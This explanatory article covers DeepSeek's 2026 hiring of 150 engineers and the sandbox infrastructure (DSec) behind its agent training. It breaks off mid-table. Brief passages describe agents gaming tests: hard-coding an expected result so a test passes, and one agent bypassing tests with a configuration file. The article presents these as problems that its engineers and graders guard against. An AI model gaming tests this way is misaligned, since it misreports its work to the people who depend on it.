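# DeepSeek's September 2026 plan to hire 150 engineers for systems and applications

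## What is DeepSeek, and what did it announce in September 2026?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. In early September 2026 it advertised about 150 engineering posts. Cui Tianyi, who leads DeepSeek's Harness team, published the openings on the social network X. His team builds the software that turns the company's models into agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The posts are for server-side developers and for engineers who will work on the computing platform that the agents run on. In *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*, a report for the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, Tao (2026) pointed out that none of the posts is a research position. Tao also relayed analysts' view that competition in AI is shifting away from the models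 themselves.

Press accounts differ by a day on the date of the announcement. In *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*, dated 8 September, Yicai reports that Cui posted "last night", and the outlet's longer Chinese report, *DeepSeek再度大规模招人* (刘, 2026), dates the post to the evening of 7 September. Tao reports that the company opened the positions on Tuesday 8 September. The earlier date is probably right for the post, because 龙 was already quoting Cui's words by 10:12 on Tuesday morning in *DeepSeek大扩招！一口气开放150个后端/服务端工程师岗位*, on the financial site Wallstreetcn. The news seems to have spread on Tuesday. *DeepSeek再度扩张！大规模招聘150人*, from the Shanghai outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), gives 8 September as the day its reporter learned of the plan.

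### The company and its year

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 in Hangzhou, in eastern China. DeepSeek became famous worldwide with R1, a model that writes out its working before answering. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) dates R1 to 20 January 2025. Muller (2026), in *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*, recalled the "shockwaves" that the company's low-cost chatbot caused that year. DeepSeek is also widely used in China. Yicai cites figures from the data firm Quest Mobile showing that DeepSeek had 129 million monthly users in June 2026, third among Chinese AI applications after ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen.

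DeepSeek publishes many of its models with open weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without going through DeepSeek. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, reported that the two V4 models were released under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and that the downloads are 865 and 160 gigabytes. DeepSeek also runs the models itself through an app, a website and a paid service for developers, and much of the engineering work is in running these services.

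Experienced engineers were not what Liang looked for at the start. According to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, he built the research team around doctoral students from China's top universities, and in 2023 he said that most core technical posts had gone to people no more than a year or two out of university. The September notice is aimed mainly at engineers with two to ten years of work behind them, although 刘 adds that new graduates may apply too. It would be too much to call this a reversal, since the early recruits were there to do research and the new ones are not. But it is a different sort of hiring, and it followed a crowded half-year:

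- **March 2026.** Cui joined DeepSeek to head the new Harness team. He had spent nearly nine years at the trading firm Jane Street and four at TSY Capital, a Hong Kong trading firm he co-founded, as Chow (2026), in *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*, reported. On 24 March Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) counted 17 openings, several of them for work on agents.
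- **24 April.** DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models, the large V4-Pro and the smaller, cheaper V4-Flash. In the announcement DeepSeek (2026) said that V4 was already doing agent coding work inside the company.
- **20 May.** Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, wrote on X that the company was forming a team to build a coding harness from scratch, according to 李 (2026), in *DeepSeek急急急缺人！外国人也要*.
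- **June.** DeepSeek closed its first funding round, at 50 billion yuan. On the weekend of 20 and 21 June Cui complained on X of an acute shortage of staff; he was interviewing every day, Chang reported in the South China Morning Post. Late on 25 June the company posted openings across several social networks and set out to at least double every department, as described in Caixin's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026).
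- **31 July.** The full version of V4-Flash replaced the preview for developers, in a public beta.
- **August.** The full V4-Pro followed on 13 August. Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) described it as an attempt to regain ground against domestic rivals. In the same month the Harness team put out its first product, a developer preview of DeepSeek Harness, with the source code.
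- **7 September.** Cui advertised the 150 posts.

The June hiring drive was broader than the September one. Liu (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*, quoted the company as saying that "humanity is on the eve of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities). Cui's case for the September posts was much more practical, but it involves some technical terms.

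### One repair job, from model to back end

Suppose the owner of a small online shop finds a fault in its billing program. A customer with a 10 per cent discount orders goods worth 100 yuan and should pay 90, but the program charges 81 because it takes the discount off twice.

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a continuation, one small piece at a time. If the owner pastes in the faulty code with a description of the problem, the continuation will, with luck, be a corrected version. The model gets this ability from training, which sets its weights, the numbers it uses to compute the continuation. Training starts with useless weights and adjusts them over an enormous quantity of text until the model predicts text well. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software or people score the attempts, and the training program adjusts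 the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each piece of text.

Running the finished model is called inference. The distinction between training and inference matters for both cost and hardware. DeepSeek trains a given version of a model before users ask it questions, but inference happens again for every question, so its cost rises with use.

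Up to this point the owner does most of the work, copying the code out, pasting the correction back, running the program and returning with the next error message. An agent takes over those steps. It searches the shop's files, opens the one that computes the bill, runs a test order and gets 81. It then changes a line, runs the order again and gets 90.

A model cannot do this alone, because it only produces text. When its output is a request to run the test order, other software has to run it and put the result into the model's next input. That software is the agent harness. DeepSeek's recruiters sum up the relation as "Model + Harness = Agent", and 量子位's *DeepSeek缺Agent人才缺疯了！负责人各种贴广告* compares the model to a car's engine and the harness to its steering wheel, gearbox and brakes. A harness also has to keep records. According to DeepSeek's product page, the company's own harness, DeepSeek Harness,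 stores everything that goes into the model during a session in a log that the software can only add to, so a developer can later trace where an agent went wrong.

An agent's mistaken command could wipe the shop's order records instead of correcting one line. Developers therefore let an agent work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment holding a copy of the program. If the agent wrecks the copy, they throw it away and start another. Developers often build sandboxes using containers, which package a program with the files it needs and isolate it from other programs running on the same machine.

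The owner sees only a window with some text in it. Out of sight, servers check the account, find a machine with room to run the model, start the sandbox, save the log and work out the charge. Engineers call these hidden servers and their software the back end. The owner may not even know that DeepSeek is involved, because a firm that sells coding tools to shopkeepers can have its own software send the requests to DeepSeek and pay for the answers. It does so through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests and replies. The firm's programmers choose a model by putting its name in the request. Since 10 September, for instance, the name "deepseek-flash" has selected V4.1-Flash, the successor that DeepSeek released three days after Cui's post.

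### Why DeepSeek wanted the engineers

Cui's explanation, which 澎湃新闻 quotes at length, is that the volume of data and the numbers of machines, containers, training tasks, evaluation tasks, agent environments, users and requests are all rising steeply. Most of these appear in the shop example. The faulty billing program could serve as a training task, with an agent trying the repair repeatedly in fresh sandboxes. It could also be an evaluation task, a set problem for measuring how good a model has become. The agent environment is the sandbox and the files and tools needed for the repair. Requests can grow faster than users because a chatbot may answer a question with one run of the model, while an agent needs a new run for each step.

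Cui then argues that anything in computing becomes vastly more complicated once there is a lot of it. He gives no example, but suppose a server breaks down once every three years on average. A company with ten servers has about three breakdowns a year, and somebody can deal with each by hand. With 10,000 servers, it has about nine a day and needs software that detects failures, moves the work elsewhere and makes sure that nothing is lost or done twice. That software can fail too. Cui concludes that DeepSeek's existing back-end systems will gradually stop meeting its needs, so the company must hire many people to upgrade, maintain and rewrite them.

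This reasoning is sound, and engineers at any fast-growing internet company would recognise it. How well it fits DeepSeek is harder to judge from outside, because the passage gives no figures for the quantities it lists. Growth may not be the only reason for the hiring, either. 龙 attributes the hiring to engineering debt, the backlog of repairs and rebuilding that growth leaves behind, and not to a change of technical direction. But the same article quotes Cui as saying that there are lots of "new directions, new systems, new needs" to work on, so Cui seems to want people to build new systems as well as rewrite overloaded ones.

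Cui also introduced his explanation of why the company needed so many people as his "personal understanding". The openings are DeepSeek's, since 龙 reports that the notice lists the company's own recruiting address for applications. But the reason for them comes from Cui, a team head who was trying to attract applicants, and DeepSeek had asked readers in April to rely only on its official accounts for news about the company. His post is not a statement of company strategy, though he is better placed than any reporter to know what his team lacks.

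Job notices have some value as evidence. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) argue in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, that Chinese laboratories have to disclose which skills they want in order to hire the right people, which gives outsiders clues to their plans. DeepSeek's record offers a modest example, since it was advertising for agent specialists in March and had released an agent harness by August. Notices are less useful for measuring how many people a company hires. DeepSeek said it wanted "about 150" people, but it may fill fewer of the posts, fill them slowly or change its mind. In late October, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) relayed a report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng that the team was growing rapidly. DeepSeek was already trying to double every department, so the report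 does not show how many of Cui's 150 engineers had started work.

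## What work would the 150 engineers do?

DeepSeek divided the posts into two tracks covering eight areas. Six areas are in server-side (back-end) development. The other two are in what DeepSeek calls agent elastic computing, the systems that create sandboxes for agents on demand and remove them afterwards. "Elastic" means that capacity grows and shrinks with need. Press accounts give the total of about 150 but don't break it down by area. 智东西's *DeepSeek急招150人，会用Agent成了硬性要求* (2026) treats the server-side track as the main one, which is a guess but seems likely because that track has three times as many areas.

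*DeepSeek一口气扩招150人！0个AI研究岗* (梦晨, 2026) gives the fullest account of the duties, going through the job descriptions area by area. The areas differ most in who depends on the work.

### Work for researchers

The model research platform is for DeepSeek's own researchers. Its engineers would build the steps of research into a shared system so that researchers can propose, test and revise ideas faster. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a change in training makes a model better at repairing billing programs. Without a platform, she has to find free machines, copy the data to them, start the run, restart it if it crashes overnight, and paste the scores into a spreadsheet beside last week's. With a good platform, she submits the change once and software does the rest. DeepSeek wants the engineers to find such problems by spending time with researchers as they work, instead of waiting for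 requests.

Researchers also depend on both elastic computing areas, because DeepSeek's agents train in sandboxes that its DSec platform (DeepSeek Elastic Compute) supplies. DSec already hosts many thousands of sandboxes, according to 刘. Engineers in the first area build and run the platform. They have to notice users' half-formed wishes and turn them into reliable features, which 梦晨 likens to a cross between product work and programming. Suppose a researcher who has trained agents on small programs now wants them to practise on a whole online shop, with a working database and a fake payment service. An engineer would have to decide what the sandbox contains and give the researcher a way to request ten thousand copies of it.

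The second elastic computing area is low-level work, and 龙 lists its subjects as operating system kernels, virtualisation, storage and networks. A kernel is the core of an operating system and shares the processor, memory and devices among programs. Virtualisation makes one physical machine behave like several separate ones. Applicants have an advantage if they have pushed some part of an operating system to the limits of the hardware. This work would matter to DeepSeek because small savings add up over many sandboxes. For example, cutting a sandbox's start time from two seconds to half a second would save about 17 days of machine time over a million practice attempts.

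DeepSeek told applicants that DSec needs changes at every level, from the operating system up to the software that schedules the sandboxes, and that many of these changes have never been made before. This is a recruiter's description, and cloud companies have rented out isolated computing environments for years, so the claim of novelty is most believable for the work specific to training agents.

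### Work for other engineers

Engineers working on internal development tools would mainly serve DeepSeek's own programmers. The job description lists their tasks, which include work on a unified system for testing and releasing code changes (CI/CD, or continuous integration and continuous delivery), monitoring and alarms, moving large amounts of data between clusters of machines, and automating routine operations. DeepSeek also wants them to explore a more experimental use of agents, which would diagnose faults and trace their causes. If a service slowed down overnight, for example, an agent could first read the logs and then give the engineer on duty a short list of possible causes.

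The engineers working on agent framework components are to build one framework for connecting and running agents. Suppose one team has a coding agent and another has a search agent, and each team has written its own code to start its agent, give it tools and record its steps. If the same fault is in both teams' recording code, each team has to fix it separately. With a shared framework, an engineer would fix it once. This area is the closest to what Cui's Harness team does, but it produces components for other software rather than a finished product.

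Data engineering serves nearly everybody, since it runs from model training to the online services. The task DeepSeek names is to turn raw logs of what people do in the app into figures the business can use, without help from other engineers. For example, an engineer might record every press of the button that asks for a new answer and produce a daily chart of how often users were dissatisfied. The description lists the usual tools: Kafka, which carries streams of records between programs; Spark and Flink, which process them; and Iceberg and ClickHouse, which keep the results in tables and answer queries about them.

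### Work for developers and app users

Only two areas directly serve people outside the company. One of them, the DeepSeek API area, serves paying developers. Its engineers would handle the whole path of a request and develop the API together with the company's internal inference software. For example, a customer's faulty program might suddenly send ten thousand requests a minute. The API would have to hold back the excess so that other customers still get their answers, and charge correctly for the requests it accepted.

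Engineers in the online services area would support DeepSeek's own app and website. DeepSeek says these have "tens of millions" of users a day, which is consistent with Quest Mobile's figure of 129 million a month. To give an example that isn't in the notice, a user might begin a conversation on a phone and continue it on a laptop. The servers have to store each message once and in the right order, even if one server breaks down in between.

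### Whom DeepSeek wants

Most of the posts are in Beijing, though some can be based in Hangzhou instead. DeepSeek described the recruitment as a large, long-term investment. It is aimed mainly at engineers with two to ten years' experience, but new graduates can also apply.

智东西 reports an online commenter's complaint that this range shuts out anybody over 35. The complaint has some merit, because a person who starts work at 22 reaches ten years' experience at 32, and one who stays on for a master's degree reaches it at about 35. DeepSeek allows exceptions for outstanding candidates, but 智东西 writes that these apply to age, while 刘 writes that they apply to years of experience. 刘 is probably right, because the Harness team's June advertisement for researchers relaxed the years of experience in almost the same words.

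Applicants must already use AI agents for programming, and use them well enough to write sound code in languages and fields they have never worked in. This requirement caught reporters' attention. Applicants may leave much of the coding to the agent, but they must control the design and make the difficult technical decisions themselves. They must also notice when an agent proposes something faulty and step in.

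The shop's billing program, which charged 81 yuan instead of 90, shows why DeepSeek would ask for that last ability. An agent told to make the test pass could remove the second discount, which is the right repair, or it could insert a line that returns 90 whenever the order is for 100. Both versions pass a test that tries only that order, but the second will charge the wrong amount for almost every other order. An engineer will see this at once by reading the change, but not by looking only at the test result.

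梦晨 concludes that experience with a particular language, tool or type of project matters less than it did. The list only partly supports this, since data engineering names specific tools and the low-level area favours people who have already done difficult work of the same kind. DeepSeek seems to want engineers who have the usual expertise and can also work in unfamiliar areas with an AI agent's help. For the server-side posts, it also wants people who started using AI in their work and lives earlier than others, and who have studied the technology behind AI products as well as trying them.

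### How the June openings differed

The notice of 25 June was much broader. Alongside its pledge to at least double every department, DeepSeek advertised jobs in seven areas: full-stack development and algorithms, core AI systems, operations and maintenance, product, model data strategy, deep learning research, and corporate functions such as human resources. (Full-stack developers work on both the visible part of a product and its back end.) Full-stack development and algorithms had the most job types, with eight, including the Harness team's openings.

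DeepSeek was almost certainly hiring for 33 types of job in June, though the figure is sometimes given as 27. Xu's *DeepSeek on hiring spree* (2026) gives 33, as do Liu and Tao. The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) analysed the individual listings on DeepSeek's recruitment site and found more than 30 categories. DeepSeek could hire any number of people for each type, so the 33 cannot be compared with the 150 engineers in the September plan.

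Some of the June posts were clearly for research. 罗 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布招聘信息，包含算法、运维、职能部门等七大类*, highlighted openings for "Frontier" researchers, who would study how models could keep learning after training or improve themselves. Other posts had little to do with research or back ends. DeepSeek wanted people to manage training data in medicine, law and languages other than English, and a data product manager for "emotional intelligence". It also had an opening for people of extraordinary ability from any professional background, and 刘 noted that DeepSeek counted an unconventional path in life as an advantage for that role.

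In June, DeepSeek promised newcomers the most important tasks straight away and opened every post to interns. By September, it was looking first for people who had done this kind of work before, which makes sense for systems that must not fail while millions of people are using them.

Cui's own team had advertised three jobs in June, which 量子位 described in detail:

- **Harness researchers** would work on open problems, such as what an agent should keep in its memory over a long task and how several agents can share a job. They would also design tests of how well agents perform. DeepSeek asked for at least two years of research experience, a master's degree and publications of some weight, with exceptions for outstanding candidates.
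- **Harness engineers** would design and write the product, using DeepSeek's own internal tasks to find out where it fell short.
- **Harness product managers** would link the researchers and engineers with users and with the outside programmers who contribute to open-source software. This job was full-time only, while the other two also took interns.

Both the researchers and the engineers would work with the people who train the models, so that the model and harness could develop together. None of the three jobs reappears in the September list. Cui published that list, but much of it, such as the API and the online services, is well outside a harness team's usual work, so it would be a mistake to assume that all 150 engineers would join his team.

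However, DeepSeek was probably already trying to fill roles in both September tracks, and Cui was asking for many more people to do the same work. The openings that DeepSeek highlighted in June included server-side development engineer, and Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek发布招聘广告* (2026) also lists engineers for agent infrastructure. Bloomberg saw an advertisement for an agent infrastructure engineer in March. That title probably covers the same work as September's "agent elastic computing".

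### Are these research jobs or application jobs?

Tao and 梦晨 both emphasized that none of the 150 posts is for AI research. This is true of the job titles, but it could easily mislead a reader about the purpose of the jobs, because three of the eight areas (the research platform and the two that work on DSec) exist mainly so that researchers can train and test models. DeepSeek told server-side applicants that the platform's reliability directly affects how fast its models become more intelligent. It told low-level engineers that their work determines how varied and efficient agent training can be.

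梦晨 reads most of the list as one process, in which a model attempts tasks in sandboxes, the platform records what happened, and the records become data for improving the model. This reading is fair, though the API and the online services fit it less well. It suggests that DeepSeek still wants to build better models, since most of these jobs would help it do so.

DeepSeek also kept advertising work on the models themselves. IT之家's *DeepSeek 招聘新岗位，加码 AI 智能体开发* (2026) reported that on 30 November the company was recruiting for teams that develop agents for office tasks and for operating a computer. Those recruits would look for weaknesses in the agents, build evaluations and prepare high-quality data, and they needed to understand the basics of training a model. TechNode's *DeepSeek Expands Hiring for AI Data-Center Infrastructure* (2026) described openings in August for people to plan, build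 and test data centres in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. The September batch is only one part of DeepSeek's recruitment, so the absence of researchers from it is weak evidence about the rest.

In the Global Times headline, "systems" describes the list better than "applications" does. Online services is the only area devoted to DeepSeek's own application, and the work there is on the servers behind it. The API area helps other companies build applications, and the remaining six areas are for systems that customers never see. The June list had more application jobs, including product managers and developers for the visible part of the app.

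None of the eight areas is for AI safety, sales or customer support. Sandboxes have some bearing on safety, but DeepSeek presents the work on DSec as a matter of reliability and efficiency. The June drive included a product operations job concerned with "experience and service", perhaps the nearest thing to customer support. The Strategist also found a cybersecurity project among the June openings for engineers who prepare data for coding agents. Applicants had to be able to write code that exploits software flaws, and they would train agents to find such flaws. This is security work on other people's software, which is different from making DeepSeek's own models behave safely. None of the June job titles named in press reports is for AI safety or sales, although those reports do not list all 33.

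## Why does training AI agents put so much load on back-end systems?

Training an agent takes ordinary servers as well as the specialised chips that run the model, because the agent needs something to act on. Each practice attempt needs its own sandbox, and a training job starts thousands of attempts at almost the same time. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports DeepSeek's measurements of this load. It was published in September 2026, the same month that Cui advertised the 150 posts.

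### One training cycle

As a training task, the repair of the shop's billing program has three parts: a description of the fault, an environment containing the program, and tests that check the repair. One complete attempt at it is a rollout. Graphics chips (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, run and train the model. Ordinary servers, built around general-purpose processors (CPUs), do nearly everything else. A cycle of reinforcement learning has five steps:

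1. An ordinary server creates a sandbox and puts the billing program into it, along with the right version of the programming language and the tools the agent will use.
2. The model acts. It produces each command on the GPUs, and the sandbox runs the command on a CPU, until the agent stops.
3. An ordinary server runs the tests on the repaired program.
4. Software turns the test results into a score, say 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This takes hardly any computing.
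5. The GPUs update the model's weights.

DeepSeek has the model attempt each task several times and compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts at the billing repair pass, the average is 0.25, so the two successes are 0.75 above it and the six failures are 0.25 below. The training program uses these differences to determine which behaviour to encourage and how strongly. Each attempt changes the files, so each needs its own sandbox. A job with 2,000 tasks and 16 attempts at each would need 32,000 sandboxes.

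Some developers use two sandboxes per attempt. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that Amazon built for training coding agents. When an agent stops, the service copies the agent's changes into a fresh sandbox and runs the tests there, which makes it harder for the agent to tamper with them. An earlier agent had bypassed the tests by adding a configuration file. In one short trial, 640 graded attempts used 1,281 sandboxes.

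GPUs are expensive, so DeepSeek tries not to leave them waiting for the slowest attempts. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the same GPUs alternate between running attempts and updating the model. Once enough results have come in, the training program pauses the unfinished attempts, updates the weights, and resumes the attempts with the new version of the model. The sandboxes have to stay in place during the pause.

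They must also survive longer interruptions, because more urgent work can take over a job's GPUs at any time. Restarting unfinished attempts would waste the work already done. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 explains that it would also distort the training. Short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so the model would gradually learn to write shorter ones.

### What the sandboxes demand

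Most of DeepSeek's sandboxes are containers or microVMs. A container shares the kernel of the machine it runs on, so it starts quickly and uses little memory. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. According to *Tide* (2026), a paper on running agents in microVMs, hosting companies prefer them because they put a stronger boundary between users. MicroVMs start more slowly than containers and use more memory. DeepSeek mainly uses containers for software repairs and general tool use, and microVMs for security tasks and agents that operate a computer.

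Containers on the same machine share a kernel, so a command that crashes the kernel can bring down all of them. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had such crashes when it trained agents in ordinary containers, according to AI Engineering's *Kimi K3 Technical Report Clearly explained*. It then built a platform based on microVMs.

A single DeepSeek job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes, and a typical job that uses containers creates thousands. The requests arrive close together because no attempt can begin until its sandbox is ready. In a week's sample from early 2026, the median lifetime was 17.4 minutes for container sandboxes and 15.5 minutes for microVMs, and the longest-lived 1 per cent of each type lasted more than three hours.

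The sandboxes do very little for most of that time. About 90 per cent of them used, on average, no more than 5 per cent of the processor capacity they had requested, because a sandbox's CPU works only while a command is running, then waits for the GPUs to produce the next one. Yan and colleagues found the same at Amazon, where sandboxes in the attempts they sampled spent between 74 and 91 per cent of their lifetime waiting for the model.

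DeepSeek can give an idle sandbox's processor time to other sandboxes, but it cannot simply delete the sandbox. The agent may have edited files, installed software or started a database, and its next command may depend on those changes. Much of the sandbox's memory therefore stays occupied while it is idle, which makes memory harder to share than processor time.

Storing the environments also adds to the load. DeepSeek builds its coding tasks from public code and from its employees' and partners' sessions with coding agents. Each program needs its own files and particular versions of other software. The environments used in one week totaled more than 130 terabytes, far more than a single server can store.

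Few sandboxes share an environment. Within a job, the median container environment served three sandboxes and the median microVM environment only one. A server therefore gains little from keeping a copy of an environment it has just used, and when many new sandboxes start at once, reads from central storage surge. Most of the effort of copying a whole environment is also wasted, because sandboxes read only 4 to 13 per cent of the data in samples covering five programming languages.

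DeepSeek's storage problem comes largely from its choice to train agents on a very wide range of tasks. Amazon's runs, by contrast, used a standard public collection of coding problems, and each needed only 24 to 88 environments. In one group of runs, about 80 per cent of requests for the same environment came less than ten seconds apart, so a copy was often still available.

Preparing those tasks for training takes sandboxes too. One agent examines a piece of software and designs a task, and a second sets up the environment and tests it. Several others then attempt the task, and another checks their work for signs that the task is faulty or that an agent could cheat. If the task fails inspection, an agent repairs it and the checks begin again.

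### How uneven is the demand?

DeepSeek divides DSec into units, each with nearly 160 servers. One unit starts about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, an average of about 35 a second. The peak rate is above 5,000 a second, more than 140 times the average.

The same figures give a rough idea of how many sandboxes should be running at once. With a steady flow, the average number present equals the rate of arrival multiplied by the average stay. (If two customers enter a café every minute and stay for half an hour, the café has about 60 customers.) The median container lifetime of 17.4 minutes is 1,044 seconds, which gives:

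3,000,000 ÷ 86,400 × 1,044 ≈ 36,000 sandboxes

DeepSeek reports a peak of about 380,000, more than ten times this estimate.

Part of the difference comes from using the median lifetime. The rule requires the mean, and a few very long lifetimes raise the mean without moving the median. If nine sandboxes last 17 minutes each and one lasts three hours, the median is 17 minutes but the mean is about 33, so an estimate based on the median would be about half what it should be.

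Even so, long lifetimes probably don't explain the whole gap. If the mean lifetime were three times the median, about 109,000 sandboxes would be running on average, and the peak of 380,000 would still be three and a half times that. For 380,000 to be the average, the mean lifetime would have to be about three hours, and few sandboxes last that long. This calculation is rough, since the lifetimes come from one week in early 2026 and may have grown since. But the bursts are also clear in the creation rates, which don't depend on lifetimes.

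The size of the jobs helps explain the bursts. Twelve of the largest jobs running together would account for the entire peak, and fewer than a hundred would account for all the sandboxes a unit starts in a day. Amazon saw the same unevenness on a smaller scale. One group of training runs created 1.8 sandboxes a second on average, but requests reached 132 in one second when two runs started together.

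A platform built only for the average rate would need about 15 minutes to start one of the largest jobs, nearly as long as a typical sandbox lasts. DeepSeek therefore has to build for a rate much closer to the peak. At the peak, a unit has about 13 sandboxes for each of its 30,000 processor cores and roughly 0.66 gigabytes of memory per sandbox. A sample request in the DSec paper is for four cores and about 4 gigabytes, and the system works only because most sandboxes leave most of what they request unused.

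### Is the difficulty in the hardware?

Yan and colleagues estimated that sandboxes cost only 1.7 to 4.0 per cent as much as the GPUs in three of Amazon's four groups of runs. Waiting for sandboxes didn't slow training much either. In the training steps that the team traced, waiting for the agents' own sandboxes took at most 0.9 per cent of the time, and waiting for the fresh sandboxes used in testing took 4.5 to 6.8 per cent when the service created them on demand. Running the tests usually took longer than either wait.

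Failures did more harm. In Amazon's fourth group, only 69.5 per cent of recorded attempts to start an agent got a sandbox, though this figure exaggerates the damage because it counts every retry as a new start. Twelve of the 39 runs had trouble with the shared service that approves new sandboxes, while the other 27 got one 99.7 per cent of the time. On another occasion, an evaluation sent requests too quickly and disrupted other teams' jobs as well.

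Amazon's experience suggests that the hard part is approving, placing and cleaning up thousands of sandboxes at once without letting a fault in one shared service stop everything. More servers alone would not solve this. DeepSeek was advertising for the kind of engineers who could work on the problem, though Amazon's standard cluster software differs from DeepSeek's, and the two companies may have different weak points.

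### How DeepSeek compares with other developers

DeepSeek's load is much larger than Amazon's. Amazon's service created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs over two weeks in October 2026, about as many as one DSec unit starts in a day. At most 11,858 ran at once, and those were unusually small.

Other developers' figures are closer to DSec's. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, or about 3.6 million a day. The comparison with DSec is loose, because a mathematics rollout may need no sandbox and a coding rollout may need more than one. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with 51 million microVM sandboxes, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. One DSec unit would take 17 days to start that many.

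Two other Chinese companies have published how many sandboxes their systems can run in parallel. Kuaishou gives "tens of thousands" in its *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), and Alibaba's Qwen team gives 10,000 in its *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026). Both figures are capacities rather than records of actual use, but they are well below the peak of a single DSec unit. Large-scale agent training is now common among developers, and DeepSeek is near the top of those that have published figures.

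### Does growth force DeepSeek to rewrite its systems?

DeepSeek built DSec between its V3 and V4 models because the number and variety of its training environments were growing quickly. By the V4 preview in April 2026, one DSec cluster was managing hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. Training V4.1, which DeepSeek released less than five months later, increased the demand to millions. These figures are approximate, so the growth could be anything from about double to more than tenfold. Even 2 million sandboxes would need six DSec units at the peak level of 380,000 per unit.

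The demand will probably keep rising. DeepSeek did not substantially change its training method for V4.1, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes essentially all the improvement from this stage of training to larger, more varied and more easily checked tasks and environments. If that is right, the company has a strong reason to keep adding sandboxes.

The history of DSec partly supports Cui's argument that growth forces the company to rewrite its systems. The first version of DSec had to supply many kinds of environment quickly. At V4.1's scale, DeepSeek found that the main difficulties were now spreading the work across a data centre, keeping one experiment from harming another, fitting more sandboxes onto each server, and containing agents that had become more capable of causing trouble.

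Before V4.1, the software that directed an agent's steps ran inside the GPU job, so an interruption destroyed it even though the sandbox survived. DeepSeek then had to use a log of past commands to resynchronize the two. In April, the company presented this log as one of DSec's main features. For V4.1, it moved the directing software onto DSec's ordinary servers, where it survives GPU interruptions, and the training system no longer needs the log for recovery.

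DeepSeek made this substantial rewrite mainly to deal with interruptions, but also because of the number of sandboxes and because it wanted to train with many different agent harnesses. Much of the April design was still in place in September, including the four types of sandbox, the shared file system and several of the main control programs, so DeepSeek has extended DSec at least as much as it has rewritten it.

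Cui's argument is therefore strongest for the two elastic computing areas, whose engineers would work on DSec. The growth in sandboxes is much weaker evidence that DeepSeek must rebuild its API or the servers behind its app, because the load on those systems depends on customers.

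## How does DeepSeek's platform for agent sandboxes work?

DSec connects the programs that train DeepSeek's agents to the ordinary servers that run the sandboxes. When a training program requests a sandbox, DSec finds a server, sets up the environment, carries the agent's commands in and the results out, and cleans up afterwards. All of DeepSeek's agent training and testing from V3.2 to V4.1 ran on it. Most of what outsiders know about DSec comes from the company's own paper, which became public on 23 September 2026, sixteen days after Cui's post. TechNode's *DeepSeek details DSec sandbox infrastructure for agent training* (2026) covered the paper the same day.

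### One request from start to finish

Suppose a training program needs a sandbox for repairing the shop's billing program. It sends a request to a gateway, where DSec checks that the account has permission to create sandboxes. A program called the placement engine then chooses a server.

The placement engine picks a few servers at random and uses the least loaded of them, rather than searching the whole cluster for the emptiest server. It does this because its information is always slightly out of date. Another program, the watcher, collects figures from the servers at intervals, and thousands of requests can arrive between two collections. If every request went to the server that looked emptiest in the latest figures, they would all land on the same machine.

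Random sampling spreads requests across servers and still avoids busy ones most of the time. Suppose 16 of the 160 or so servers in a unit are overloaded. A single random pick would land on an overloaded server 10 per cent of the time, but three picks would all be overloaded only about once in 1,200 times.

Several copies of the placement engine run independently. Each adds its own recent placements to the watcher's last figures, which makes them slightly less out of date. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* says DeepSeek built this engine instead of using standard cluster software such as Kubernetes because sandboxes don't need every copy to have the same picture of the cluster at every moment, as long as no server exceeds its capacity.

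Each server enforces that condition with a program called edge, which checks the server's actual free capacity before accepting a sandbox. If there isn't enough, edge rejects the sandbox and the placement engine tries another server.

After edge accepts the request, it sets up storage, applies the rules on which network addresses the sandbox may reach, and starts the sandbox. A small program inside the sandbox keeps a connection open to edge. When the agent sends a command, this program passes it to a shell session (a text interface for typing commands) and returns the output. A sandbox can have several sessions, so the agent can leave the shop's database running in one and place a test order in another. If the connection closes, edge marks the sandbox as failed. When the task ends or the sandbox reaches its time limit, edge frees the resources.

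When DeepSeek's own servers are more than 80 per cent busy, DSec's placement engine sends some requests for containers to machines rented from a cloud company. These machines need the right files nearby, so DeepSeek keeps a 30-terabyte collection there. It covers the files that 70 per cent of container tasks read, and the other tasks have to stay on DeepSeek's servers. In one unit, 200 rented machines handle about 30 per cent of the overflow at peak times.

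### Four types of sandbox

A researcher can choose among four types of sandbox by changing one setting in the request. The faster types generally give weaker isolation.

| Type | What it is | Speed and room | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function call | A short piece of code that runs in a container already waiting for work | Almost no start-up delay, but nothing carries over to the next call | As for a container |
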